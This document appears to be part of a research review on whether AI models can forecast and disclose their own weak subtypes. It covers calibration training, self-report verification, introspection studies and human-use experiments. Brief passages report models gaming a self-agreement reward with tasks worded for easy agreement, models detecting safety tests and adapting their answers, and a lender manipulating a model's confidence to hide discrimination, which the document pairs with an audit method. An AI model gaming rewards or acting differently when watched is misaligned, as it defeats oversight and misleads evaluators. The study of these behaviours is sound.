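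Training with both rewards worked well on new trivia questions. The published figures imply that before training, the smallest model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, said yes for 58% of the questions it got right and 50% of those it got wrong. After training, the shares were 58% and 23%.

Park and colleagues also tried two existing methods on versions of this model. The first, which trains a model to refuse questions outside its knowledge, cut accuracy from 43% to 21%. The second, which trains calibration directly, reduced calibration error from 0.80 to 0.08. A developer who measured only calibration would have thought the problem nearly solved, but the AUC rose only from 0.67 to 0.70, compared with 0.75 for Park and colleagues' method.

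### New subjects and languages

Trained confidence carried over to new kinds of questions, but less reliably. In this table, "before" means the model before any of the training described here.

| Study and training questions | New questions | AUC before | AUC after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues: exam subjects, school maths, trivia | Common misconceptions | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
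| | Medicine | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| | Law | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Damani and colleagues: two-paragraph questions | Six other sets (average) | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Damani and colleagues: maths | Five other sets (average) | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

For GPT-4.1 mini, average calibration error on the three new subjects fell slightly, although it nearly doubled on one of them. The error fell far more on new questions from the training subjects, for example from 0.75 to 0.06 in school maths. But the researchers had filtered both the training and test sets, removing many of the questions on which all ten replies agreed. That left an unusually large share of questions the model got wrong, so the improvement on ordinary maths questions would probably be smaller.

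On the six new sets, Damani and colleagues' model had a calibration error of 0.21, which is large but clearly better than the 0.46 of a model with ordinary training. They also found that, on one set of commonsense questions, the ordinary model looked well calibrated because it nearly always stated 85–100% confidence and happened to be right about 90% of the time. A subtype can look safe in the same way if the model's usual confidence happens to match its accuracy there.

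Training in one kind of judgement did not reliably improve another. Steyvers and colleagues found that training a model to state its confidence did not make it better at choosing which of two questions it was more likely to get right, and training on such choices did not improve its stated confidence. Training on both improved both in GPT-4.1 mini. In Llama 3.1 70B, it improved stated confidence, but the model's choices were worse than after training on choices alone. A forecast for a whole subtype is a third kind of judgement, so training on single answers may not improve it. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' self-assessment, lists whether such skills are general or specific to a task as an open question.

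Park and colleagues tested transfer in more ways than the other studies did. Their main measure, d′, is zero when a model outputs "yes" equally often for right and wrong answers, and they treat a value of 1 as moderate. On three other sets of factual questions, the smallest model's d′ rose from 0.30 to 1.12, from 0.19 to 0.79 and from 0.39 to 0.66. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, also improved on all three, but by less.

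Two of their other tests look weaker on closer inspection. The smallest model trained only on English questions, and its d′ also rose in Chinese, Korean and Spanish. But in Chinese it got only 5.9% of questions right, and its yes or no on whether it knew the answer matched the result only 8.4% of the time. It must therefore have claimed to know more than nine in ten of the answers it got wrong, which would have given a Chinese-speaking user almost no warning.

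In the other test, Park and colleagues taught the model the answers to half of a set of questions about fictional events, then trained its self-reports on ordinary trivia. Teaching only half the answers created a boundary in a known place, between facts the model had been taught and facts it hadn't. Its d′ on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65, which they see as evidence that it draws on its internal state. However, the model got 51.1% of the questions right, and its self-reports matched the results 49.0% of the time. Always saying no would have matched 48.9% of the time. If all three published figures are correct, the model must have said no to almost every question, so the higher d′ depends on a small number of yes answers.

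All three studies report results by dataset, which is too broad to show whether confidence drops on a weak subtype. Park and colleagues discuss how a model could appear to improve without judging individual questions. It might learn that it does well on questions about actors and badly on those about historical events, then answer yes or no by topic. They regard this as a shortcut to rule out, but it would be useful for disclosing a hidden boundary. Scores by topic would show whether the model had learned it.

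### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Answer keys are expensive, so *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) tries to train a model almost without them. The model invents tasks that it considers feasible or infeasible for itself, guided by a few examples from a set of 100 that people had checked. It then judges eight times whether each task is feasible. The reward is the share of judgements that agree with the majority, so six "feasible" and two "infeasible" earn 0.75. The researchers train the model on these rewards and repeat the cycle up to 30 times.

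The reward never depends on whether the model can do the task, so a model that calls a task feasible eight times gets the full reward even if it would fail every time. During training, the models also began to produce very simple or very complex tasks with wording that made agreement easy, and the researchers had to filter these out. The published settings list a temperature of zero for the judgements, which is puzzling because that normally makes a model repeat itself almost exactly and would leave little disagreement to learn from.

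Kale and Dhami report a 28% gain in accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, which is a relative gain from 33.6% to about 43%. Accuracy here means how often the model's later judgements of its own tasks matched its earlier ones. On SelfAware, an outside test with 500 answerable and 500 unanswerable questions, Llama's F1 score rose from 56.1% to 63.1%. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of target cases that are flagged. If the score was for detecting unanswerable questions, as is usual, a model that called every question unanswerable would have scored 66.7%. Qwen2.5 7B scored 68.3%, barely above that.

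The results also combine all the questions. Since nobody can answer the unanswerable ones, the test measures a difficulty shared by all models and provides little evidence about any one model's particular weaknesses.

### What missing and wrong labels teach

A subtype can't affect the reward if it never appears in the training data. Fine-tuning on agreement has the same problem, and it can go wrong even when the subtype is present. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, the model was right on 95% of common cases and 45% of rare ones. Suppose it gave the same reply ten times out of ten to every question. Accuracy at that level of agreement would be 90%, so the model would learn to state 90% confidence for both subtypes. Without any rare cases in the data, it would learn to state 95%, which is 50 points too high for the rare subtype.

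A developer who has subtype labels can set a separate target confidence for each subtype. Steyvers and colleagues note that Lin and colleagues did something similar in 2022, giving all questions from the same subtask the same target. For an unlabelled subtype, the best hope is that the model's replies vary more where it is weak. A model that has learned in general to report lower confidence when its replies disagree could then do so on that subtype too. This can't help when the model makes the same mistake every time.

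Wrong labels are worse than missing ones because they reward false confidence. Suppose a detector is right on 40 of 100 untreated pneumothoraces, and the doctor who labelled the X-rays also overlooked 30 of the 60 it misses. 70 of its answers would then match the labels. Scored against those labels, the accurate confidence of 40% has an average squared error of 0.30, while a confidence of 70% has 0.21. More training on these labels would make the detector more confident in the cases that both it and the doctor miss.

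Labels can be at least this bad in practice, as they were for worn joints in the limb X-rays that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues audited.

### A separate detector or a hand-over rule

A developer can leave the model unchanged and train a second system to predict its errors. Damani and colleagues did this with another copy of Qwen2.5-7B, which read the first model's reasoning and answers. After training on maths, this second copy separated right from wrong answers better than their main method on familiar problems (AUC 0.78 vs 0.67) but worse on new subjects (0.55 vs 0.60). The gap on new subjects was wider after training on the two-paragraph questions (0.58 vs 0.68).

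A separate detector therefore seems a reasonable choice when the cases will stay similar. It doesn't alter the model's answers, and a hospital could in principle build one for a product it can't retrain. But it means running two systems, and it learns from the same labelled errors, so it shares the problem of missing subtypes.

Neither method accounts for how well a person would do on the cases passed on. Suppose a model is right on 40% of one subtype and 80% of another, while a doctor is right on 45% and 98%. A rule based on the model's confidence would hand over the first subtype before the second, although the doctor would improve accuracy by only 5 points on the first and by 18 on the second. A *learned deferral* rule is trained to make this comparison. It needs past cases with the model's answer, a person's answer and the correct one, and it passes a case on when the expected benefit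 outweighs the person's time. Collecting enough human answers on a rare subtype may be harder than collecting the correct diagnoses.

*Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* (Alshamlan, 2026) tested a simpler method, a fixed threshold, on a model that classifies brain scans. The system withheld a prediction if its confidence was below 60% or if its probabilities were spread too evenly over the possible answers. It withheld 18 of 1,000 predictions, 12 of which were wrong. The error rate was 3.40% on all the images and 2.24% on those that remained.

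That is a good result for 18 extra readings. A perfect rule that withheld the same number would have reduced the error rate to 1.63%. But 22 of the 34 errors still came with no warning. The result is also based on very few cases. There is no record of which images Alshamlan used to choose the thresholds, so they may suit these images better than new ones.

The overall figures don't show whether the 22 remaining errors were concentrated in one type of tumour, and overall accuracy can hide such a weakness. Another network in the same study, which graded tumours called gliomas as high-grade or low-grade, was right on 74% of image slices but recognised only 9% of the low-grade ones. Calling every slice high-grade would have been more accurate, at 79%.

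### Flagging a weakness or removing it

A developer with enough labelled cases to train a reliable flag could often use them to improve the answers instead. Suppose retraining raised the invented detector's sensitivity on the 50 rare patients from 40% to 80%. Misses would fall from 30 to 10 without anyone having to read extra scans. Flagging every rare case might save more patients if the doctor reading the flagged scans were very good, but it would create extra work every day the detector was in use.

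The two approaches can also work together. In *Search2Skill*, Ye, Lan and colleagues (2026) let four Qwen3 models choose between answering science questions directly and searching the web first. The models searched 27–36 percentage points more often on questions they went on to get wrong, so their choices gave some indication of their weaknesses. The researchers then trained smaller models to search when it was likely to help and to turn what they found into reusable instructions. Average accuracy on new questions rose by 5.1 points for Qwen3-4B and 6.6 points for Qwen3-8B.

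They also report results by subject. In a test where the models could add to their instructions as they went along, Qwen3-8B improved in all six subjects:

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 64.8% | 71.6% |
| History | 58.8% | 65.1% |
| Philosophy | 58.3% | 68.7% |
| Science | 45.6% | 63.2% |
| Management | 41.4% | 50.0% |
| Law | 39.5% | 45.4% |

The gains reached subjects well outside the main training, which had covered physics, chemistry, finance, business and economics. But law was still the weakest subject, and its gap with maths grew slightly, from 25.3 points to 26.2. Someone using the improved model for legal questions would need a warning as much as before.

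Retraining can also cause new failures. In one version of their maths experiment, Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on examples of careful doubt. Its calibration improved, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% after ordinary training. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning but then gave an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a warning against this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

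Flagging makes most sense when the weakness can't be removed soon. A hospital may be using a product that only the manufacturer can change. Or a small pneumothorax may not be visible on the X-ray, so more training wouldn't help and the patient needs a different scan. Retraining is the better choice when the subtype is common, good labels exist and people have little time to check. After retraining, the developer has to test every subtype again, because a flag trained on the old model's errors may warn about cases the new model handles well and miss the ones it now gets wrong.

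## How a model's self-report can be verified

Suppose a language model reports that it correctly answers 90% of questions about contract law but only 60% of questions about tax. A law firm would want to know whether these figures are right and whether they will still be right in a year. The firm might also ask whether the report contains any information specific to this model. If the report only reflects which topics are hard for most models, published results for other models would be just as useful.

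### Recording forecasts before the test

To test accuracy, a developer lists the subtypes, asks the model for a forecast on each one, and stores the forecasts where nobody can change them. Someone then scores the model on cases that played no part in its training or its forecasts, and compares the errors in the forecasts with those of a simple baseline.

If the firm wants to use the model's forecasts to decide which questions to give it, the model has to make those forecasts without solving the questions first. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of language models taking a graduate economics exam, each model rated the difficulty of every task from 1 to 10 in a new conversation, with an instruction not to solve it. The models could pick out the hardest tasks, but below that level their ratings barely tracked whether they succeeded.

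The baseline matters because a forecast can look informative and still be worse than a cheap alternative:

| Subject (invented figures) | Model's forecast | Other models' average | Result on 60 fresh cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 90% | 85% | 88% |
| Employment | 85% | 70% | 67% |
| Tax | 80% | 60% | 45% |

The model ranked the three subjects correctly, but its forecasts were off by 18 percentage points on average, compared with 7 for the other models' results. If an earlier test had measured the model's overall accuracy at 67%, forecasting 67% for every subject would have been off by only 14 points.

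A record of past answers can be a stronger baseline. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on answers from eight models, each marked right or wrong. On new questions from the MMLU test, it predicted which answers were right much better than the far larger Llama3-70B's confidence did, with an AUC 0.265 higher. It transferred less well to other sets of questions, so the record should come from cases like those the system will meet.

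Sometimes a model also gives a reason for its weakness, and a developer can test that reason by removing the supposed cause. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) describes a system that does this automatically. In one example, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program containing a function with two inputs named "max" and "min", and it misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30. If the model had attributed its mistake to the names, this result would have supported that explanation. Each investigation costs roughly $1–2.

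### How many cases a test needs

A model that gets every test case right may still have a substantial error rate. The usual upper limit is the error rate e at which a clean result on n cases would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly e = 3 / n

Sixty cases without a failure put the upper limit on the error rate at about 5%. A single failure would raise that limit to 7.7%. To lower it to 1%, the developer needs about 300 cases without a failure.

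Finding the cases can be harder than scoring them. If a subtype makes up 1% of all cases, a developer needs about 6,000 random cases to get 60 of that subtype on average, and about 7,300 to be 95% sure of getting at least 60. To put a 1% upper limit on the error rate, the developer would need about 30,000 random cases. If hospital records show which patients have the subtype, the developer can select those patients directly and avoid most of this work.

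Sixty cases are enough to detect a badly wrong forecast but not a slightly wrong one. If a model gets 24 of 60 right, that rules out a forecast of 90%, but forecasts of 30% and 50% are both still plausible. Measuring accuracy to within 5 points would take about 370 cases.

The developer also has to decide in advance which results to publish. Suppose a model has a 5% error rate on each of 20 subtypes and is tested on 60 cases of each. There is a 61% chance that at least one subtype will show no failures. If the developer then advertises only that subtype, the 5% upper limit on its error rate is no longer reliable.

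### Whether a model has private information about itself

A model has *privileged access* if it can use information about itself that an outside observer cannot. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Looking Inward* by training two models on the same examples of one model's behaviour. If that model then predicts its own behaviour better than the other model does, it is probably using information that wasn't in the examples.

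Researchers asked models to predict simple properties of answers they had not yet given, such as the second letter or whether a number would be even. After training, Llama 3.1 70B was correct about its own answers 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o was correct about Llama's 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on its own answers, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o's. Since each model was better at predicting itself, a difference in general ability can't explain the result.

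The advantage did not extend to every kind of prediction. Llama was right 74.5% of the time about whether a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would change its answer, but GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. For properties of long answers, such as the sentiment of a film review, the models did no better than guessing the most common result. More importantly for competence boundaries, the experiments tested whether models could predict their answers, not whether they could predict if those answers would be right, so a model could correctly predict the second letter of a wrong answer without indicating that the answer was wrong.

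In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept this as evidence of privileged access but not of introspection in a strong sense, which they argue requires a model to represent something about its own internal states, beyond using them. Binder's models may have worked out the answer internally and then read off its second letter, which Binder and colleagues also consider a likely explanation. Singh and colleagues did not rerun the experiment. Whether this counts as introspection hardly matters to a user, because an internal simulation that correctly predicted failures would be just as useful.

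Singh and colleagues also raise a more important objection, to earlier research in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own internal activations. They found that a simple classifier given only the input text predicted the labels just as well, so the models may not have used their activations at all. A test of self-reports about ability needs the same control, a predictor that is given the questions but has no access to the model.

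A model that can report one kind of internal state may still be unreliable when it reports its own abilities. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that some Claude models could sometimes detect concepts planted in their activations. But Lindsey also notes that models sometimes claim knowledge they lack or deny knowledge they have.

Several other comparisons found no advantage for a model judging itself. Xiao and colleagues trained Llama3-70B to predict whether it would answer MMLU questions correctly, and its predictions were right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, trained to predict Llama's results, was right 78.2% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour. Training improved the predictions, but neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other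 model did. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) reports a similar result for models judging the temperature setting, which controls how random their output is. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), describes the overall evidence as mixed.

### Shared difficulty in what models state

The broadest test of models' stated confidence supports the view that it mostly reflects how hard a question is for models in general. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer each of a set of questions from six benchmarks. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were harder. They differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they answered "no".

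Moran and Whiting then compared the models in pairs to test whether a model that said it could answer a question did better on it than one that said it couldn't. They used a version of Kendall's tau, which is zero when there is no relationship. The average was 0.037 on general-knowledge questions and 0.025 on olympiad maths. Even these small values seem to come from differences in overall ability, because a stronger model can both say "yes" more often and be right more often. Among models of similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on five of the six benchmarks.

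The exception was MATH, a set of competition problems, where the average was 0.072. When asked whether they could solve a problem, models trained to reason at length often solved it first and based their reply on the attempt. Nearly all of the relationship came from pairs in which only one model had this training. Confidence based on an attempt can still be useful, but it may take as much computation as answering, and it doesn't show that the model can recognise its weaknesses in advance.

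One typical model per benchmark (two for general knowledge) was also asked each question 20 times, and its share of "yes" replies was used as a confidence score. In six of seven comparisons, a score based on one reply from each of the models predicted that model's results better than its own 20 replies did. On MATH, for example, GPT-4o's own replies predicted its results with an AUC of 0.630, compared with 0.742 for the replies of all the models.

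The models' written reasoning contained some information that their replies left out. A simple classifier that counted features such as "maybe" and "wait" in the question and the reasoning beat the repeated replies on three of the six benchmarks. But the classifier was trained on graded answers, so its results don't show what the models could report unaided.

### A small private signal for facts

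In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) looked for private information in models' activations instead of their replies. They gave questions to three models with 7–9 billion parameters, recorded the activations before each model answered, and trained probes to predict whether the answer would be right. Some probes used the activations of the model that was going to answer, and others used those of a different model given the same question.

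Across all the questions, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions. A probe that perfectly predicted one model's results on the factual questions would therefore be right about the other model about 80% of the time, without any information specific to that model.

To remove this effect, the researchers looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now gave better predictions for all three models on all three datasets, but they gave no advantage on maths questions.

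The average gain on factual questions was about 5%, but this is not 5 percentage points of accuracy. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUC:

gain = (AUC from own activations − best AUC from another model) / (1 − best AUC from another model)

In a version of the test that added a larger model, the gain for Gemma-2-9B on trivia questions was 6.8%. The published figures imply that the AUC rose from about 0.50, which is chance, to about 0.53. With the best layer of each network instead of an average over layers, the AUC rose from about 0.48 to 0.56.

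Even this gap may overstate the value of a model's own activations. On the selected questions, one model fails whenever the other succeeds. If the second model's activations suggest that it is about to succeed, they mislead a probe that uses them to predict whether the first model will succeed. This lowers the probe's score and may explain part of the gap. A developer also can't identify these questions without knowing the correct answers, so the gain would be hard to use in practice.

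Moran and Whiting tested what models state, while Ashuach and colleagues tested what a probe can extract, so their results are compatible. Most of what predicts success is difficulty that models share. For factual questions, the activations also seem to contain a little private information, but models don't appear to include it in their stated confidence. Kim and Moon found something similar with images, where a model's answer probabilities revealed more about its own weaknesses than its forecasts did.

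Facts may differ from maths because training determines which facts a model has memorised, while the difficulty of a maths problem depends largely on the problem itself. In Ashuach and colleagues' tests, the advantage on factual questions was close to zero in the early layers and grew in the later ones, which would be consistent with a signal from memory. But probes only show a correlation, and the main tests used small models. Moran and Whiting's method could also miss a weak signal, because most of their analysis used one yes-or-no reply per question.

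Neither study compared subtypes within a task. To do so, a developer could use Kim and Moon's partial correlation, which controls for shared difficulty.

### Whether a report stays accurate

An update can change which subtypes a model handles badly, and the model's self-report may not change to match. Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions of its own behaviour matched the new behaviour more often than the old (35.4% of the time against 21.7%), but most of them were wrong.

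In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to explain its own behaviour while that behaviour was changing. The explanations kept up with the changes as long as at least 70% of the training explanations matched the model's current behaviour. At 60% or below, they stopped matching either the new behaviour or the old. A developer who trains a new version on self-reports from an old one could therefore make the new version's reports less accurate. The safe course is to collect new forecasts whenever a new version is due for testing, starting with the subtypes where errors do the most harm.

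Even if the model stays the same, a report of its overall accuracy can become wrong when the share of rare cases changes. Separate forecasts for each subtype would still be correct, and a hospital could calculate the new average by counting its cases of each subtype. But if a new scanner made the rare cases harder to read, the subtype forecasts could also be wrong, and the hospital would have to label new cases to find out.

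Regular checks can catch such changes. Suppose a subtype had a 5% error rate when the developer tested it, and the hospital now scores 60 new cases every few months. If the hospital investigates whenever it finds seven or more errors, about 3% of checks will be false alarms if the error rate hasn't changed. If the error rate has risen to 15%, each check has about an 82% chance of catching it. A rise from 5% to 8% would be much harder to detect in a sample of this size.

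Results may also fail to carry over to everyday use if a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. OpenAI says its newer models can often recognise tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

### Proving that uncertainty is genuine

A company might also have a motive to make its system look less certain than it should be. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lender that wants to avoid certain customers. The lender lowers its model's confidence on their applications, so the system abstains and the customers face a long review instead of a rejection. From the outside, this would look like a responsible system disclosing the limits of its competence.

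The researchers showed how to do this with the CIFAR-100 photographs. They trained a classifier to sort the pictures into the 20 broad categories, then trained it further to be unsure about willows, one of the five kinds of tree. For each willow, the training target gave the correct category this probability:

0.15 + 0.85 / 20 = 19%

Each of the other 19 categories got about 4%. The correct category still had the highest probability, so the classifier was still right on 92% of willows, and its overall accuracy stayed at 84%. An audit that measured only accuracy would have missed the change. But an auditor can also check for poor calibration, and a classifier that is right 92% of the time at about 19% confidence is badly calibrated.

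A company may not want to hand its model to an auditor, so Rabanser and colleagues used a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method that lets someone prove a statement without revealing anything else. The auditor learns only whether the model passes the audit. The company commits to one version of its model so it can't swap in another during the audit, and the auditor supplies cases with known answers. The company then proves that the committed model produced the confidence scores, and that the gap between confidence and accuracy in every confidence bin is below an agreed limit.

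In the willow experiment, the calibration error in the targeted bin was 0.58, which is above any reasonable limit. The average calibration error also rose, from 0.066 to 0.182. Willows are only 1% of the pictures, so changing the classifier's confidence on them could move the average by at most 0.02. The extra training must have changed its confidence on other pictures too.

A failed audit doesn't prove dishonesty, because models are often badly calibrated by accident. A passed audit is reliable only if the test set includes enough cases from every subtype a company might target. When the researchers removed willows from the test set, the manipulation became much harder to detect. Running the proof separately for each subtype would also stop calibration errors on different subtypes from cancelling out, but would require more cases.

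The time and data a proof requires depend heavily on the size of the model. On a laptop, the proof took 0.42 seconds per case for a small loan model. For ResNet-50, an image network, the researchers estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of data per picture. At those rates, 6,000 cases would take 42 minutes for the loan model, and 23 days and 7.6 terabytes for the image network. Today's leading language models are far larger than either.

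### Subtypes missing from the list

A model can pass the test on every listed subtype and still have a hidden competence boundary. Suppose 2% of the cases in a listed subtype belong to an unlisted subtype, on which the model always fails. A random sample of 60 cases would contain none of these about 30% of the time. If one or two turned up, the developer could easily mistake the failures for scattered errors. Accurate self-reports on the listed subtypes wouldn't reveal the boundary, because nobody had asked the model about the unlisted one.

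Testing random cases from the whole task puts an upper limit only on how much unlisted subtypes add to the overall error rate. If 6,000 random cases produced no failures, the developer could be 95% confident that the model fails on no more than 0.05% of cases. But the model could still fail on every case of a subtype that makes up 0.05% of the task, which would mean 500 failures in a service that handles a million cases a year. If a model is wrong 5% of the time, an unlisted subtype on which it always fails could be much larger.

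A slice discovery method may find a pattern in the failures, or a model's self-report may include a weakness that nobody had thought of. The developer can add either one to the list of subtypes and test it on fresh cases, but results on the listed subtypes cannot show that the list is complete.

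## Experiments on how people use disclosed limits

A correct warning about a weak subtype helps only if it leads users to make better decisions. Most users get no such warning and have to work out a system's limits from the answers they see.

### Learning a boundary from experience

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied this with an online game. Workers on a simulated assembly line decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI system called Marvin. They could accept the advice or press a button that gave the correct answer but earned nothing. Accepting earned 4 cents when Marvin was right and cost 16 cents when it was wrong, so it paid off only if Marvin had more than an 80% chance of being right. The workers could not judge the objects themselves, so they could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed. The researchers hired 25 workers for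 each version of the game.

In the simplest versions, Marvin always failed on objects with two particular features, such as small circles, and never on others. One worker first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and needed dozens of rounds to work out that colour didn't matter. Workers earned less when the failures followed two such rules instead of one, or when the objects had more features.

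Workers found inconsistent failures harder to learn. They still improved with practice when Marvin failed on 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and never on others. When it failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the rest, the share of workers making the right choice stayed close to half. Real boundaries usually have some errors on both sides, as this one did. The payoffs may have made this pattern harder to learn, because accepting Marvin's advice on the safer objects earned only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, so a worker who never trusted Marvin lost little. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to filter out spam, so ordinary users may learn less than these results suggest.

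People who understand a boundary can sometimes avoid it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), a review of a research programme on explainable AI, describes a battle game in which researchers had planted failures in the AI. In one version, the AI stopped attacking when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this could lure the enemy out of that corner. The review suggests that a simpler, more consistent AI may be a better partner than a more capable but unpredictable one.

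### Guessing from one answer to the next

People often decide what else to trust a language model with after seeing only a few of its answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how people make that decision. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and revised their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks ranging from school subjects to reasoning puzzles.

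For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer to one didn't change people's expectations about the other. The researchers trained a small language model to predict when an answer would change them. It predicted that a wrong answer would do so 46% of the time and a right answer 32% of the time. People therefore seem to learn more from failures, but they see few of them when a model is seldom wrong.

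People also expect a model to perform similarly on similar questions, which it doesn't always do. Llama 2 70B correctly tracked the positions of players in one football puzzle and failed on a nearly identical one. Participants who saw the first answer became more confident that the model would get the second right.

Because of such expectations, a model can be at least as good as another on every question and still serve its users worse. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do advanced calculus but not basic calculus. A user who sees the second model solve an advanced problem may trust it with basic ones too, and get wrong answers. The first model's user never asks it about calculus, and so avoids these errors.

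The researchers then simulated people choosing questions for eight models. GPT-4 did best when the simulated users required only 50% confidence before relying on a model, but worst when they required 99%. The researchers concluded that larger models can create false confidence. However, the scores at 99% ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, based on 500 pairs of questions. At that setting, the score is almost entirely the average doubt people would have about questions the model gets wrong. People would have given every model a roughly 60% chance of answering correctly on the questions it failed. These results better support the conclusion that people could not predict the failures of any of the models. Developers have long since replaced all eight, so the ranking is only of historical interest.

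### Telling people about a weak subtype

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested short messages about the types of item an AI often gets wrong. Each of 225 online workers classified 30 items in one of three tasks, either alone, with an AI's answers, or with the answers and the messages. The researchers scripted the AI's answers and told participants it was 90% accurate. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only two of five items from one weak subtype and one of five from another. The messages appeared on those ten items and either gave the AI's accuracy for "this type of instance" or named two classes it often confused.

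| Task | Subtypes with messages | Accuracy with AI and messages, compared with no AI (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Under 50 words; more than three exclamation marks | 6 to 22 points higher |
| Naming birds | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | 0 to 16 points higher |
| Classifying satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference |

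These comparisons combine the effect of the AI with that of the messages. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the AI with messages and the AI without them in any of the three tasks.

The messages clearly helped with the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people working alone, even though they knew the AI sometimes made mistakes. With the messages, people no longer did worse, presumably because they could tell the woodpeckers apart once they had a reason to look closely.

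On the kinds of review that the AI judged poorly, the messages made no significant difference. Unaided participants got only 56% of all reviews right, so they couldn't rely much on their own judgement. They could still have used the messages by reversing the AI's answers. A review is either real or fake, so if the AI is right about only 20% of reviews with many exclamation marks, the opposite answer is right for 80% of them. Participants evidently didn't do this consistently. In the satellite task, people were right about 90% of the time without help, which left little room for improvement.

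In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) taught people about an AI's strengths and weaknesses before they started working with it. Their algorithm looked for groups of cases in which people tended to rely on the AI when they should have ignored it, or ignored it when they should have relied on it. A language model then described each group, and participants learned these descriptions as rules. In an earlier experiment by the same team, participants had to describe the groups themselves, and only half did so accurately. The students who examined slices of classifier errors had similar trouble.

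One task was to spot traffic lights in blurred road photographs, with 50 participants in each experimental group. The other was to answer exam questions from MMLU with help from GPT-3.5, which is now obsolete.

| Accuracy | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after learning the rules | 82.6% | 74.4% |
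| People with AI and advice on each case about whether to use it | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI, rules and advice | 79.9% | 73.7% |

Learning the rules raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points, the only significant improvement over people who had the AI alone. People taught rules based on groups from Domino, the slice discovery method, were 80.4% accurate. The difference in accuracy between the two sets of rules could easily be due to chance, so it isn't clear that the new algorithm found better rules.

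Training made no difference on the exam questions. The researchers suggest that people had much less knowledge than GPT-3.5, and that its explanations sometimes already showed uncertainty. Advice on each question seemed to make results worse, though the 5-point drop was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The advice also added about six seconds per question.

All participants, even those without training, also saw a card with the AI's accuracy on different kinds of case. On traffic lights, people with the card and the AI did no better than people working alone. The study had no group without the card, so it can't show whether the card helped. Some of the card's rows were almost impossible to use. The AI was 62% accurate on images with one to four traffic lights and 86% accurate on images with none, and anyone who knows which of these rows applies already knows the answer.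 A table of weak subtypes can guide decisions only if users can recognise a case's subtype before they know the right answer.

### Wording on a single answer

A model can also express doubt in the answer itself. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini were right. All three models have since been replaced. When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.59–0.60. The models' own answer probabilities, which participants did not see, had an AUC of 0.75–0.78.

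The researchers then had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence rose with the certainty expressed. It also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

In this experiment, the wording didn't depend on whether the model was unsure. To estimate the effect of honest wording, the researchers kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's answer probability. With these responses, people were better calibrated and better at recognising wrong answers. This may understate the benefit, because people might learn to rely on warnings from a system whose wording was consistently informative, and nobody in the experiment used one.

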